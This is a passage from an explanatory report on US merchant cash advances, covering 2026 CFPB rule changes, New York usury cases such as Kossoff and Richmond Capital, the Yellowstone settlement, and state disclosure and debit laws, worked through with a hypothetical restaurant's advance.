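Other laws still provide some protection. The Fair Housing Act covers loans connected with housing, which leaves out most restaurants. State laws may be more useful to business owners. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) reports that New Jersey's rules expressly allow disparate-impact claims over lending, and that regulators in states including California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York may still pursue them. Federal courts could also disagree with the CFPB, since the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact and the agency acknowledges that courts make the final decision on what a law means.

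On May 27, 2026, two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two private companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued to overturn the rule in federal court in Washington, D.C. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and skipped required procedures, and that its acting director's appointment made the rule invalid. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes BLDS as a provider of statistical analysis to lenders and others, and SolasAI as a software developer. Both companies could lose business if the rule stands, because lenders that no longer fear disparate-impact claims may buy fewer tests for bias.

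The plaintiffs also object to parts of the rule that could affect steering. Regulation B has long banned statements that would discourage people from applying because of a protected trait. The revised version covers statements of intent to discriminate, and it does not treat encouraging messages aimed at one group as discouraging others. Good Morning America reported that the plaintiffs fear lenders will advertise in mostly white neighborhoods and leave minority communities to high-cost lenders.

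The rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs, which ECOA allows for groups that would otherwise struggle to borrow. Such a program could have led a bank to start lending to a group it had misjudged, much as the subsidy does in Bouyamourn and Tolbert's model. The CFPB believes ECOA's ban on discrimination should limit these programs too.

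### Is an advance "credit"?

The CFPB's other 2026 change concerns reporting under Section 1071, which requires lenders to report data on small-business applications, partly to help enforce fair-lending law. Outside this reporting, Regulation B largely prohibits lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, so regulators and researchers usually have to infer them.

The CFPB's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on May 1, greatly narrowed a 2023 rule that lenders had never had to follow.

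| | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders that must report | At least 100 covered loans a year for two years | At least 1,000 covered loans a year for two years |
| Firms counted as small | Revenue of $5 million or less | Revenue of $1 million or less |
| MCAs | Included | Excluded |
| Farm loans and very small loans | Included | Excluded |
| Prices and reasons for refusal | Reported | Not reported |

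The restaurant is now too large to count as a small business under the rule, so even its application for an ordinary bank loan would go unrecorded.

The CFPB argues that a long-term data program should begin with common products and large lenders, and expand later. It compares this with federal mortgage data, which started with a few items in the 1970s. It also says that a demanding rule could drive lenders out of the market or produce poor data. It estimates that the new rule will cover 92% to 93% of small-business loans from banks and other deposit-taking lenders, compared with 94% to 95% under the old one. The estimate excludes the nonbanks that sell the most expensive credit.

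Community groups replied that the rule hides the part of the market where abuse is most likely. Members of Congress called the remaining data too thin to be useful, and a community bank trade association called the exclusions "loopholes" that favor lightly regulated competitors. Some community banks, however, supported excluding merchant cash advances. According to GAO, the federal spending watchdog, the CFPB listed a lower risk to lenders' reputations from public analysis of the data as one of the benefits to lenders.

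In 2023 the CFPB decided that every MCA was "credit" under ECOA. It distinguished MCAs from factoring because in an MCA no customer yet owes the money being sold. The CFPB now thinks that conclusion was premature, because MCAs vary, states have begun to regulate them, and few courts have considered how ECOA applies. It also rejected the funders' argument that no MCA is credit, citing evidence that some involve debt and that funders pursue owners whose firms have no revenue left. It could not find a clear line between MCAs that are credit and those that are not, so it excluded them all, including those it accepts may be loans. It left concerns about predatory MCAs to federal and state enforcement agencies.

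The exclusion applies only to data reporting. *CFPB Retracts Prior Position*, which the law firm Goodwin wrote for funders, warns that they still face uncertainty over ECOA's ban on discrimination and its requirement to explain refusals. The restaurant's owner has both protections if the advance is credit, but may have neither under ECOA if it is a sale. Contract terms that expose an owner to personal liability could therefore strengthen the owner's case for fair-lending protection, because they make the advance look more like credit.

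Banking groups in Texas and Kentucky and a funders' trade association in Florida had challenged the 2023 rule, and all three cases were still open when the CFPB replaced it. Under the new rule, lenders must start collecting data on January 1, 2028, with a grace period that year, and first report it in 2029, according to Native Finance's *CFPB Finalizes Narrowed Small-Business Lending Data Rule* (2026). The CFPB plans another rule on privacy before it publishes individual applications, so outside researchers are unlikely to see those records before 2030.

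## Loan or sale: the courts, usury limits and enforcement

Whether a merchant cash advance (MCA) is a loan or a sale also decides whether any limit on its price applies. In New York, whose law governs many of these contracts, a lender who charges more than 16% a year commits civil usury. Above 25%, it is criminal usury and the contract is void. The restaurant's advance has an APR of 115%, but usury requires a loan, which New York courts call its "rudimentary element". A funder that has really bought future sales can therefore charge any price the owner accepts. It usually doesn't need a lending license either, since most states don't require MCA funders to hold one, as NPR reported.

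Recharacterization is a court's finding that a contract written as a sale is really a loan. After such a finding, a bankruptcy court may void the contract, reject the funder's claim and make the funder return payments it has collected, according to the law firm Levenfeld Pearlstein's *Recharacterization of Merchant Cash Advance Agreements in Bankruptcy* (2025). The effect depends on the state, though. Illinois does not cap interest rates for corporate borrowers, so an incorporated restaurant there would gain much less from recharacterization than one in a state that does.

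Judges may also calculate the price differently from a lender's APR. Borrok (2023), in *People v Richmond Capital Group LLC*, a New York ruling, divided the markup by the advance, then scaled the result up to a year of 251 business days. For the restaurant:

(15,000 ÷ 50,000) ÷ (120 ÷ 251) = 0.63, or 63% a year

This is lower than 115% because the formula does not account for the debits returning the money gradually. Both figures are far above the 25% cap. Under Borrok's formula, a $15,000 markup would fit under the cap only if the restaurant took about 14 months or longer to repay. Under the APR method, it would have to take more than two years.

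### The three-part test

A borrower must repay a loan whatever happens, whereas the buyer of future sales loses money if the sales never come. New York's leading test, from the 2020 appeals ruling *LG Funding v United Senior Properties of Olathe*, applies this distinction by looking for three signs of a sale. The contract makes reconciliation mandatory, sets no fixed end date for repayment, and gives the funder no claim if the firm goes bankrupt.

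Funders' lawyers know the test and draft contracts to pass it. Bruce quotes a common clause under which the advance has no interest rate, payment schedule or collection deadline. Another clause releases the merchant from further payment if its business slows or it goes bankrupt, provided that the merchant "has not breached this Agreement". A judge who reads only these clauses will probably conclude that the advance is a sale.

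The proviso removes most of the protection the clause offers. As Levitin pointed out, a failing firm can hardly avoid breaching some other term of the contract, and the owner then owes the balance.

### Who bears the risk

Bruce argues that judges who check for the three terms one by one can miss how the deal works in practice, and that they should ask who would lose money if the expected sales did not happen.

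Factoring is a useful comparison for an MCA. Suppose a supplier sells $100,000 of unpaid invoices, and a fifth of its customers never pay. The factor loses $20,000, so it checks the customers' credit before buying and often collects the invoices itself. Suppose instead that the supplier has an MCA and owes the funder $20,000 out of the same month's sales. The funder collects in full whether 20%, 50% or 70% of customers don't pay, because it takes its money from the first dollars to reach the account. It loses only if the whole firm runs out of money, and even then it has a lien and a guarantee.

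Other facts can help a judge decide who carries the risk, such as which side keeps any surplus and how much property the lien covers. In *Shoot the Moon*, a bankruptcy case Bruce cites, the funder had personal guarantees and rights against everything the merchant owned, and the court concluded that the funder had taken essentially no risk that the receivables would go unpaid. A lien notice alone does not prove that a deal is a loan, because genuine buyers of receivables file them too.

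A funder's use of the software described earlier can't show that an advance is a loan. The software predicts whether the restaurant will fail, not whether individual diners will pay. A lender would want to know whether the restaurant will fail, but someone who truly bought a share of its future sales would need to know that too.

### The case for calling it a sale

Funders lose money when customers fail, and some judges have found that this risk distinguishes an advance from a loan. deBanked's *Recent Court Decisions Impacting Merchant Cash Advances* quotes a federal judge in New York who reasoned that the funder TVT Capital could take only 15% of a company's daily receipts, so it might never receive the full amount if sales declined or stopped. The judge concluded that repayment was not absolute and the advance was therefore not a loan.

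For years, courts usually accepted this reasoning. According to deBanked's *Legal Briefs*, one lawyer, Amos Weinberg, filed more than 100 usury suits against funders with very little success on the merits, then lost an important appeal in *Champion Auto Sales v Pearl Beta Funding*. Other merchants told a New York judge that funders had misled them into thinking they were signing loans. The judge replied that they would have realized otherwise had they used ordinary intelligence, according to deBanked's *Exercise of Ordinary Intelligence Would’ve Revealed Merchant Cash Advance Contract*. As late as November 2022, the law firm Carter Ledyard (2022) announced a judgment of almost $1.4 million for a funder it represented, after the court ruled that the customers' usury defense contradicted binding case law.

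The argument for enforcing these contracts as written is fair when the funder keeps its promises, but weaker when the funder never adjusts a payment. A merchant who can read a contract should perhaps keep to it, and investors who buy future revenue need to know that a court won't rewrite the deal afterward.

Funders can also argue that a costly advance is better than nothing. In a bankruptcy case involving the funder Funding Metrics, the court had to decide whether the failed firm had received fair value for what it gave up. No other lender would fund the firm, and the court held that "a tenuous lifeline to remain in business" was value, however harsh the terms looked in hindsight. The Minnesota court ruled the other way in the case of the insolvent company described earlier, stressing an effective rate of 84%, "far in excess" of the rate for similar transactions. An appeals court upheld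 that decision. Bruce notes that 84% is low for an MCA.

Neither court was deciding whether an advance was a loan or a sale, but the lifeline argument also applies to usury caps. By Borrok's formula, a funder limited to 25% could charge the restaurant about $6,000 for 120 debits instead of $15,000. If 17% of such restaurants failed halfway through, as in the earlier example, losses would use up about $4,800 of that, and the remaining $1,200 would not cover a $5,000 broker's commission, let alone staff. Strictly enforced, the cap would end most six-month advances to firms this risky rather than lower their price.

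Lawmakers who set a usury cap accept that result because they have decided that some credit does more harm than having no credit, even when the borrower wants it. They would be wrong about the owner with the flooded kitchen, but probably right about the owner whose restaurant loses money every day. Courts can't distinguish between these owners with the three-part test, because it depends on the contract and not on the reason for borrowing.

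### The restaurant's contract, written two ways

Suppose New York law governs the restaurant's contract. In one version, the owner may ask once a month for a lower debit, but the funder may refuse. In the other, the funder must reset the debit to 10% of actual sales within days and refund any excess, and the owner's guarantee covers only cheating, such as hiding sales.

| | Reconciliation on paper only | Working reconciliation |
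|---|---|---|
| Sales fall 40% after the 40th debit | Debit stays at $541.67 | Debit falls to $324 |
| End of repayment | 120th business day | About the 174th, or later if sales fall again |
| The restaurant instead closes after 60 full debits | Owner owes $32,500 | Owner owes nothing more |
| Likely finding | Loan at 63%, void | Sale, with no limit on price |

In both versions, the owner owes $15,000 more than the restaurant received. Price is not part of the test, so a funder could raise the factor rate in the second version to 1.50 and the advance would still be a sale. The funder might well do so, since in that version it would lose money whenever a restaurant closed.

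Many real contracts probably fall between the two. If the debit really does follow sales but closing the restaurant still triggers the full guarantee, the three-part test gives mixed results. A judge who follows Bruce would give more weight to the guarantee, because the owner would still bear the loss if the restaurant failed.

A live connection to the restaurant's bank account would make the second version easy to run, but it could also count against a funder that does not adjust the debit, because the funder would see the restaurant's earnings every day. Borrok faulted Richmond's lenders for changing nothing even though they collected bank statements every month and so knew what their customers were earning.

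### How the courts changed their minds

In 2022, by Bruce's account, most courts treated these contracts as sales, with a few outliers. By April 2025 a wave of New York decisions had gone the other way, starting with federal judges in borrowers' class actions who looked past the wording to how the contracts operated. In *Haymount Urgent Care v GoFund Advance*, the contract had all three features of a sale on its face, but the judge found that the "actual operation" of those features made it less clear whether the contract was a sale, and let the case proceed.

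In *HiBar Capital v Parkway Dental Services*, a New York court first refused to set aside the funder's default judgment, but after rehearing the matter it called the federal reasoning compelling and reversed itself. Another state judge, who had dozens of cases from one group of funders, wrote that their contract "smacks of chicanery". These rulings mostly held that a borrower deserved a hearing, not that every MCA is a loan.

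Three bankruptcy rulings show how much the outcome still depends on the individual contract. All three applied New York law, although two of the cases were filed elsewhere. In *Williams Land*, the court found that the transaction was a loan with an interest rate of 101.1% and declared the contract void. In *JPR Mechanical*, the court also found a loan and let the bankrupt company's estate recover more than $3 million in payments. In *Global Energy*, the contract required the funder to adjust payments to actual collections, set no time limit and left the funder with no claim in bankruptcy. The Maryland court found a true sale and dismissed the usury claims, as Levenfeld Pearlstein explains.

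The most recent major decision, *In re Kossoff PLLC*, came from a federal bankruptcy court in New York on July 27, 2026. Kossoff, a law firm, had signed 19 agreements with the funder Capital Stack. It received about $10.88 million and owed about $14.88 million, an average factor rate of 1.37. The firm went into liquidation after its managing member misappropriated money, and the bankruptcy trustee asked the court to treat the advances as loans. Capital Stack pointed out that its contracts were titled as purchases and sales of future receipts and stated that they were not loans.

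According to the law firm Troutman's *In re Kossoff PLLC* (2026), the court found that all three parts of the test pointed to loans:

- Capital Stack had complete discretion over whether to adjust payments, and the contracts had no way to refund what it had already overcollected.
- Daily debits were mandatory and a missed one meant automatic default, so anyone could calculate the date on which repayment would end.
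- The contracts excused a bankrupt merchant only if it had not already defaulted, and almost any firm entering bankruptcy would have.

The court also noted that the contracts did not identify the receivables Capital Stack had supposedly bought, and that Capital Stack could not collect directly from Kossoff's clients. The first version of the restaurant's advance shares nearly all of these features.

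*Kossoff* is a strong signal to funders, but it is one bankruptcy court's reading of New York law, and other courts need not follow it. The trustee can now try to void the advances and recover money, which would go first to the failed law firm's creditors rather than to the firm itself.

### Moving the contract to another state

Funders have responded to the New York rulings partly by changing their wording. Bruce observes that the name "revenue-based finance" is replacing "merchant cash advance", and that funders redraft a clause when a court rules against it. Some have also switched the governing law of their contracts from New York's to Connecticut's, as Jane's funder did.

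In the *Haymount* case, the borrowers sued under the federal racketeering law, arguing that a criminally usurious loan is an "unlawful debt". The funder answered that if the loan was usurious, the whole contract was void, including the clause that chose New York law. It argued that North Carolina law should then apply, and that because the state's usury limit does not cover loans above $25,000, there was no usury and no racketeering. The judge accepted the argument, which surprised Bruce. This reasoning lets a funder choose New York law in its contracts and abandon it when it becomes inconvenient.

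The same argument failed against the state. Richmond's lenders told Borrok that no one could call their contracts usurious without first deciding which state's law governed each one. Borrok replied that the borrowers' location did not matter because the Attorney General was challenging what New Yorkers had done in New York, under a statute that lets the office stop repeated fraud or illegality in business. The Attorney General could also prove the pattern from about 140 sample contracts, whereas a merchant who sues has only one.

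### Richmond Capital

The Richmond ruling, which followed a hearing of about seven days, gives the clearest view of how such a business worked. The state had sued three companies and four people, including Robert Giardina and Jonathan Braun, alleging rates as high as 3,910%. Borrok found one rate above 3,000% and calculated others, including roughly 2,500% a year for a merchant who received $10,000 and owed a markup of $9,900 over about ten days.

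The contracts provided for monthly reconciliation, but it never happened. Some of the lenders admitted this, and others invoked their right not to incriminate themselves. Complete records from the company that processed the automatic debits confirmed that the payments never changed. Text messages showed that the lenders thought in terms of repayment time, as any lender would. One read "I care about 110 days in 5th or 6th", meaning behind four or five earlier funders.

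That message also exposed how the lenders avoided their promise to forgive debts in bankruptcy. The contracts made merchants state that they had not pledged their receivables to anyone else, which the lenders knew was false. Every merchant was therefore in default on the day of signing, and the promise could never apply.

Some of the abuses would have been illegal even in a true sale, so a regulator who can prove them doesn't need to show that the deals were loans. The lenders advertised that they charged no upfront fees, then charged them and disclosed the real amounts only after the merchant had signed. On one deal, Braun had a listed fee of $4,999 raised to $34,999. The lenders also debited accounts on holidays and sometimes after a merchant had finished paying, and they filed false affidavits to turn confessions of judgment into court judgments. Six borrowers swore that Braun had threatened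 them or their families, and one quoted him as saying that the family would find the borrower "floating in the Hudson".

In September 2023 Borrok voided the contracts, stopped collection and ordered the lenders to refund interest and fees, but not principal, going back to June 2014. The restaurant would get back $15,000 if it had repaid its advance in full. The Federal Trade Commission had sued over the same business, by then called RCG Advances, and obtained an order banning its owner, Giardina, from the industry. It is unclear how much of the refund money has reached merchants.

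### What Yellowstone's customers received

New York's largest case was against Yellowstone Capital. In March 2024 the state sued a network of more than 30 companies and their officers for $1.4 billion, according to The National Law Review's *New York Attorney General Brings $1.4 Billion Lawsuit* (2024). The state alleged that since 2009 they had passed off short-term loans as purchases of revenue, taking fixed daily debits unrelated to sales. The Attorney General's office said the rates reached 820% a year.

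The settlement, announced in January 2025, is widely described as worth $1 billion. Goodwin's *Payday and Small-Dollar Lending* lists the settlement's parts, which are very unequal.

| Term of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Judgment against Yellowstone | $1.065 billion |
| Merchants' debts canceled, credited against the judgment | More than $534 million |
| Payment to former customers | $3.4 million |
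| Payment by two officers to the Attorney General | $12.7 million |

Former customers therefore received about a third of a cent for each dollar of the judgment. After the credit, the companies still owed roughly $530 million, but they had agreed to close their MCA business and may have little money to pay it.

The $534 million in canceled debt matters more than the cash. Yellowstone also had to drop its lawsuits and liens against merchants and guarantors, according to Latham & Watkins' *NY Attorney General Secures $1 Billion Judgment for Illegal Loans* (2025), so an owner who still owed $32,500 after closing a restaurant would no longer have to fear for the family savings. But $534 million is the debt's face value, and firms that could never have paid probably owed much of it. Merchants who had already paid in full, perhaps by taking another advance, had only the $3.4 million to share.

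Yellowstone neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Suits against successor companies and people involved in its operations were still under way in February 2025.

Cases like this are rare. Goodwin tracked five enforcement actions over payday and other small, short-term loans in 2025, down from 15 the year before, and several of the five concerned consumers. The total recovered rose from $63 million to $1.085 billion, nearly all of it from the Yellowstone judgment. A funder that avoids the worst conduct has little reason to expect enforcement action by the Attorney General.

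### Suing alone

Without the state's help, a merchant has to raise usury alone, often as a defense after the funder has sued. In a recent New York case, a company that had received $750,000 in exchange for 5.16% of its daily receipts argued that the deal was a usurious loan because the funder had withdrawn fixed amounts instead. Some larger borrowers sue first. Mike Lindell's company MyPillow and more than a dozen other plaintiffs sued two funders in Minnesota in 2024, alleging that the funders had deceived MyPillow into borrowing $1.6 million at 409%, according to Fortune's *MyPillow CEO Mike Lindell sues merchant cash advance firm* (2024).

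The restaurant's owner would recover much less, $15,000, if the court voided the advance and ordered the same refund as in the Richmond case. That would pay for 37.5 hours of a lawyer's time at an illustrative $400 an hour. Proving that reconciliation was a sham means obtaining the funder's records and questioning its staff, which could use up those hours before the case reached a judge. A funder with hundreds of similar contracts has reason to spend far more than $15,000 on its defense, because losing one case invites more lawsuits.

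In November 2026, Selyukh described Vahe Shahinian's lonely seven-year fight to recover multimillion-dollar debts from a deal that Shahinian had expected to be an ordinary business loan and now alleges was fraud. His losses were large enough to make a long case worth considering. Most owners who owe tens of thousands of dollars would have to settle, default or pay, and their contracts would never come before a judge.

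## Disclosure and licensing rules in the United States

The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires standard price disclosures for consumer credit but exempts credit for business purposes. A lender must therefore disclose the APR before a restaurant owner signs a $3,000 loan for a new kitchen at home, but no federal law requires a funder to disclose the APR of about 115% on a $50,000 advance for the restaurant, even if the owner guarantees it with the family's savings.

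Levitin argues that the usual defense of the exemption, that firms understand finance well enough to protect themselves, holds for companies with a finance department but not for most small firms. The vast majority of small firms have no employees besides the owner, and owners don't become credit experts by starting a business. In a 2014 survey by the software company Intuit, about 40% of small-business owners described themselves as financially illiterate. Levitin also suggests, while admitting it is hard to prove, that lawmakers saw little need to step in because community banks used to make most small-business loans, often under the SBA's rate caps and with a local reputation to protect. Online funders have no such caps or local reputations to restrain them.

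California passed the first state disclosure law for business financing in 2018. *State Commercial Financing Disclosure Laws*, a March 2026 overview by the law firm Venable, lists nine more states with such laws: Connecticut, Florida, Georgia, Kansas, Missouri, New York, Texas, Utah and Virginia. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Texas Enacts New Commercial Sales-Based Financing Bill Severely Restricting Automatic Debits* reports that Louisiana's HB 470 also requires disclosures for revenue-based financing. Vermont's law takes effect in July 2027. Indiana, where Jane runs her business, and North Carolina, the home of The Cut Buddy, have no such law.

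### What the states require

California, New York and Vermont require funders to state an estimated APR. Most of the other states with disclosure laws require the cost in dollars but not a yearly rate. The table draws mainly on Levitin's survey of the statutes, the text of the Texas law and the International Factoring Association's summary of Vermont's law.

| State | Financing covered | Size limit | APR required | Registration and penalties |
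|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Most nonbank business financing | $500,000 | Yes | License for commercial lenders; state regulator enforces |
| New York | Most nonbank business financing | $2.5 million | Yes | No registration; up to $2,000 per violation, or $10,000 if willful |
| Florida | Most nonbank business financing | $500,000 | No | No registration; fines start at $500 per violation |
| Utah | Most nonbank business financing | $1 million | No | Registration |
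| Connecticut | Sales-based financing | $250,000 | No | Registration; banking department enforces |
| Virginia | Sales-based financing | $500,000 | No | Registration |
| Texas | Sales-based financing | Under $1 million for disclosures, none for other rules | No | Registration; $10,000 per violation |
| Vermont (from July 2027) | Factoring and sales-based financing | Under $1 million | Yes | License; state regulator may add rules |

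State disclosure laws usually exempt banks. Florida, Georgia and Utah also exempt licensed money transmitters such as PayPal and Square, so their laws don't cover some of the platform lenders whose prices are already hard to find. The law firm Ballard Spahr notes that none of the main state laws caps what a funder can charge.

Georgia's disclosure statute also benefits funders. If a contract is labeled a purchase of receivables, that label is conclusive under the state's usury law. A Georgia restaurant would learn that the advance cost $15,000, but could not argue that it was an illegally expensive loan, however the debits worked in practice.

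### What the restaurant's owner would learn

Under California's law, the funder would have to show the owner an estimated APR of about 115%, along with the $50,000 advanced, the $15,000 cost and the expected repayment period. Because the restaurant pays daily, the funder would also have to show the average monthly cost, about $11,375.

California tightened its rules in 2025 with SB 362. A provider that mentions a charge, a price or an amount of financing to a prospective customer must now also state the APR, and it may not use the words "interest" or "rate" in a way likely to mislead. For example, a salesperson who quotes a restaurant a factor rate of 1.30 on financing with a 115% APR must also state the APR. The law also addresses claims like the "9% simple interest" that Federal Reserve researchers found advertised on a product with a far higher APR.

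In a state that requires funders to disclose only dollar costs, the owner would see the $15,000 but would have to work out how expensive that was for six months of financing. If a rival funder offered $50,000 for $62,500, repaid in 60 debits of $1,041.67, the financing would cost $2,500 less, but its APR would be about 192% and its debits would take 19% of the restaurant's sales. The size of the debits would warn a careful owner, perhaps better than the APR would, since the restaurant's immediate problem is whether it can make each payment.

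The Texas list of required disclosures is longer than most. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 700* also requires the funder to describe its claim on the firm's property, any charge for early repayment, and what it will pay the broker. The owner would learn, for example, that the broker advising them was earning $5,000 from the deal.

Texas's disclosure rules also cover renewals. If the restaurant took a second $50,000 advance halfway through repaying the first, the funder would have to disclose that $32,500 of the new money would go to pay off the old balance, and how much of that balance was unforgiven markup. That amount would be $7,500 if the markup were spread evenly over the debits.

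None of these disclosures includes the funder's estimate of how likely the restaurant is to fail, though the funder's scoring software may have produced one minutes earlier.

### Estimating an APR from sales

When repayments are a share of sales, the funder has to forecast sales before it can state an APR. It multiplies the forecast by its share to get the expected payment, then divides the total owed by that payment to get the expected repayment period. The rest of the calculation is the same as for a fixed schedule. The table shows the restaurant's advance under three sales forecasts, with the funder taking 10% of sales.

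| Forecast sales per business day | Expected daily payment | Business days to repay $65,000 | Estimated APR |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $400 | About 163 | 85% |
| $5,400 | $540 | About 120 | 115% |
| $6,500 | $650 | 100 | 137% |

A higher sales forecast produces a higher APR because the business returns the money sooner. A funder that wants its price to look low therefore has a reason to predict poor sales. California and New York limit this by requiring the funder to use either the business's average past sales over a set period or its own projection, which it must later check against actual sales.

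The table also illustrates the funders' best argument against APR. If the owner signs at an estimated 115% and sales then drop to $4,000 a day, reconciliation, if it works, stretches out repayment and the true APR falls to about 85%. The advance is then cheaper by APR, although the restaurant is doing worse. An APR is useful for comparing offers at signing, when the owner can still refuse, but it gives little indication of how much strain the advance will cause in a bad month.

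### The challenge to California's law

The Small Business Finance Association, a trade group whose members include merchant cash advance (MCA) funders, sued California's financial regulator in December 2022. It argued that the state was forcing its members to make misleading statements about their own products, which would violate the First Amendment. It also argued that the Truth in Lending Act overrode the state's law because California defined "APR" and "finance charge" differently from the federal act.

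The federal argument failed after the CFPB decided in March 2023 that the two laws could coexist. According to American Banker's *Federal judge upholds California's small-business lending disclosures*, the trial judge declined to overrule what he called the agency's "rational conclusion". Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *California DFPI Wins Big* (December 2023) reported that he also rejected the First Amendment claim.

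The trade group appealed only on free speech grounds. Courts let a state require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its products if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome. In *Small Business Finance Association v. Mohseni* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found that California's disclosure requirement met this standard.

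The funders objected to the word "fees" in the description of the APR because they call their charge a discount. The court considered this a dispute about wording and thought "discount" would probably confuse owners more. The funders also showed that estimated costs often differed from actual ones. The court replied that the form clearly labels the figures as estimates based on assumptions, and that the funders had no evidence that customers believed otherwise. It accepted that funders dislike stating an APR but did not think their dislike made the number controversial.

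The ruling, issued on April 15, 2025, is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. New York's law uses the same kind of estimate, so a challenger there would face the same arguments but might get a different result.

### Whether disclosure changes anything

California did not study the effect of its rules after adopting them, and the appeals court held that it did not need to. The court found the state's evidence of a problem sufficient. That evidence included a Federal Reserve Board study in which small firms struggled to compare financing products, and contracts from the association's members that each used different terms.

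The funders' own survey is the nearest thing to a test of the disclosures. Their expert showed some people the required disclosures for sales-based financing or credit lines, and showed others the disclosures for ordinary loans. The court rejected the survey because ordinary loans were the wrong comparison and because no participant saw the underlying contract. The judges said that, at most, it suggested the new forms were harder to understand than those for a traditional loan. That did not help the funders' legal case, but it is a reason not to assume that people will understand an estimated APR without an explanation.

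No published study appears to have measured whether these laws lowered prices or led owners to choose differently. Levitin, who wants more disclosure, grants that its general value is open to question. The effects may be modest because owners who see the APR only with the offer have already spent time applying, and if no other funder has replied, learning that the APR is 115% doesn't get them a cheaper offer. SB 362 could help more than the original law because it brings the APR into the first sales conversation, when it is easier to call another funder.

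Researchers could test New York's disclosure law by comparing financing prices for restaurants on either side of the New Jersey border and checking whether New York's fell relative to New Jersey's after the law took effect. New York restaurants receive an estimated APR, while New Jersey has only a pending bill, S1760, which Venable describes as similar to other states' laws. California requires providers to report their transactions to the state every March, which could supply part of the data.

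### Texas and the right to debit

Texas's HB 700 took effect on September 1, 2025, and the state's detailed rules followed on July 9, 2026. Funders and brokers already doing business in the state have until December 31, 2026 to register, however small their deals. Registration costs $1,000 a year plus a processing fee, and takes effect when the state receives a complete form and payment. The state doesn't examine applicants first, as a licensing agency normally would, but the regulator can suspend a registration later.

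Texas's sales-based financing law bars a funder from setting up automatic debits unless its lien ranks ahead of every other creditor's. The law was unclear about which property the lien had to cover. The bill's author and sponsor wanted it to cover the business's bank account, which usually requires an agreement with the bank. Manatt's *Texas OCCC Finalizes Rules Implementing Sales-Based Financing Law* calls this "next to impossible" for most funders. The Finance Commission of Texas' *Adopted New Rules 7 TAC Chapter 86* (2026) instead requires a first lien on all the business's receivables, which a funder can get by filing a public notice before anyone else does.

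A restaurant has few receivables other than card payments on their way to the bank, but the lien on them now determines who may debit its account automatically. If a bank already has a claim on everything the restaurant owns, the MCA funder cannot collect its $541.67 by automatic debit. If the restaurant has no earlier lender, the funder files first and collects as before. A second funder cannot set up the $437.50 debit that contributed to the restaurant's failure in the earlier example. In practice, the rule restricts stacking much more than first advances.

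The Texas rule counts a debit as automatic if the owner authorizes it in advance to recur, and it treats a bundle of pre-signed checks the same way. It does not clearly cover a payment that the owner approves on the day it is made. Platforms that work this way are already on sale, according to *Texas Opens MCA Registration Under a $10,000-Per-Violation Deadline*, a newsletter from Cobalt Intelligence, which sells business data to funders. The state could still call them a device to evade the law. If the state allows them, a restaurant short of cash could pay its staff before approving the funder's payment, though the contract might still treat the delay as a default.

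Funders can still collect through the card processor, since a share taken before the money reaches the bank is not a debit. This could push funders toward advances whose payments actually follow sales. But Bitty, CFG Merchant Solutions and Spartan Capital instead began offering Texas firms fixed-term installment loans, which fall outside HB 700 because their payments do not depend on sales. A restaurant that takes one has no right to lower payments in a slow month and does not get the HB 700 disclosures. Usury law applies to these loans unless the funder lends through an exempt bank.

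Texas's HB 700 forbids the Finance Commission to cap prices. Texas law, much like Georgia's, treats certain purchases of receivables as sales if the contract says so, but HB 700 excludes sales-based financing from this rule, so a Texas court can consider whether an advance was really a loan. The act also voids any sales-based financing contract that contains a confession of judgment. Read literally, this voids the whole contract, not just that clause.

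The restaurant's owner cannot sue under HB 700 and must instead complain to the Office of Consumer Credit Commissioner, which can order restitution. The penalty is $10,000 per violation, but neither the act nor the rules define a violation. For an unlawful debit arrangement with the restaurant, a funder could owe $10,000 if the contract counts as one violation, or $1.2 million if each of the 120 debits does. As of September 2026, the office had announced no enforcement action.

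Critics say the debit limit will leave Texas firms with less credit. deBanked's *The Battle Against MCA in Texas*, written before the bill passed, warned that it "could drive legitimate capital providers out of the Texas market entirely". Some of the bill's supporters also had a commercial interest. Cole Harmonson, who runs a factoring company, said the factoring industry "had been responsible for the MCA legislation in Texas". Factors compete with MCA funders and often hold the first lien. The size of any loss of credit is unknown because nobody has published figures for Texas advances before or after the law. The loss would fall mostly on firms whose receivables are already pledged, including those with a healthy bank loan and those on their third advance.

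Vermont's law copies the debit limit and adds a licensing requirement, disclosure of an estimated APR, and a ban on confessions of judgment. It will be the broadest of the state laws described here when it takes effect, but Vermont has few restaurants, so the law's effects on them will be hard to test.

### Levitin's federal package

Levitin proposes a federal law covering any business financing under $1 million that an individual personally guarantees, whether the contract is labeled a loan or a sale. Coverage depends on the guarantee because it makes a consumer responsible for the debt. Besides requiring disclosures modeled on the Truth in Lending Act, the law would apply each state's usury cap, with a federal ceiling where a state sets none. It would also extend the FTC's ban on confessions of judgment in consumer credit to these contracts and bar funders from requiring automatic debits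 as a condition of financing.

Funders would also need licenses, the CFPB could act against unfair or abusive practices, and a contract could not specify the law of a state with no connection to the firm. That last rule would have helped Jane, whose contract specified Connecticut law.

A funder could avoid these requirements by giving up the personal guarantee. Many owners would find that a reasonable trade-off, because the funder would bear more of the loss if the business failed. Requirements that apply only when there is a personal guarantee would also leave out most platform lenders, which often take none.

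Levitin concedes that the package would raise costs and could reduce credit. He argues, however, that lawmakers have already accepted this tradeoff for consumers, and that a restaurant owner is similar enough to a consumer to get the same treatment, whatever that treatment is. His argument is consistent, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is whether a consumer cap is right for a six-month advance to a risky firm.

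### A 25% cap in New York

New York's proposed End Loan Sharking Act (S1726 in the Senate, A4918 in the Assembly) would extend the state's usury laws to all "financing arrangements", including MCAs, and count fees toward the 25% criminal limit. Funders would need a state license, and the attorney general would gain powers over their contracts. Grant Phillips Law's *The New York Law that Could Eradicate Merchant Cash Advances* (January 2026) reported that the bill was still in the Senate Rules Committee. If it does not pass by the end of 2026, when the legislature's two-year term ends, it will have to be reintroduced.

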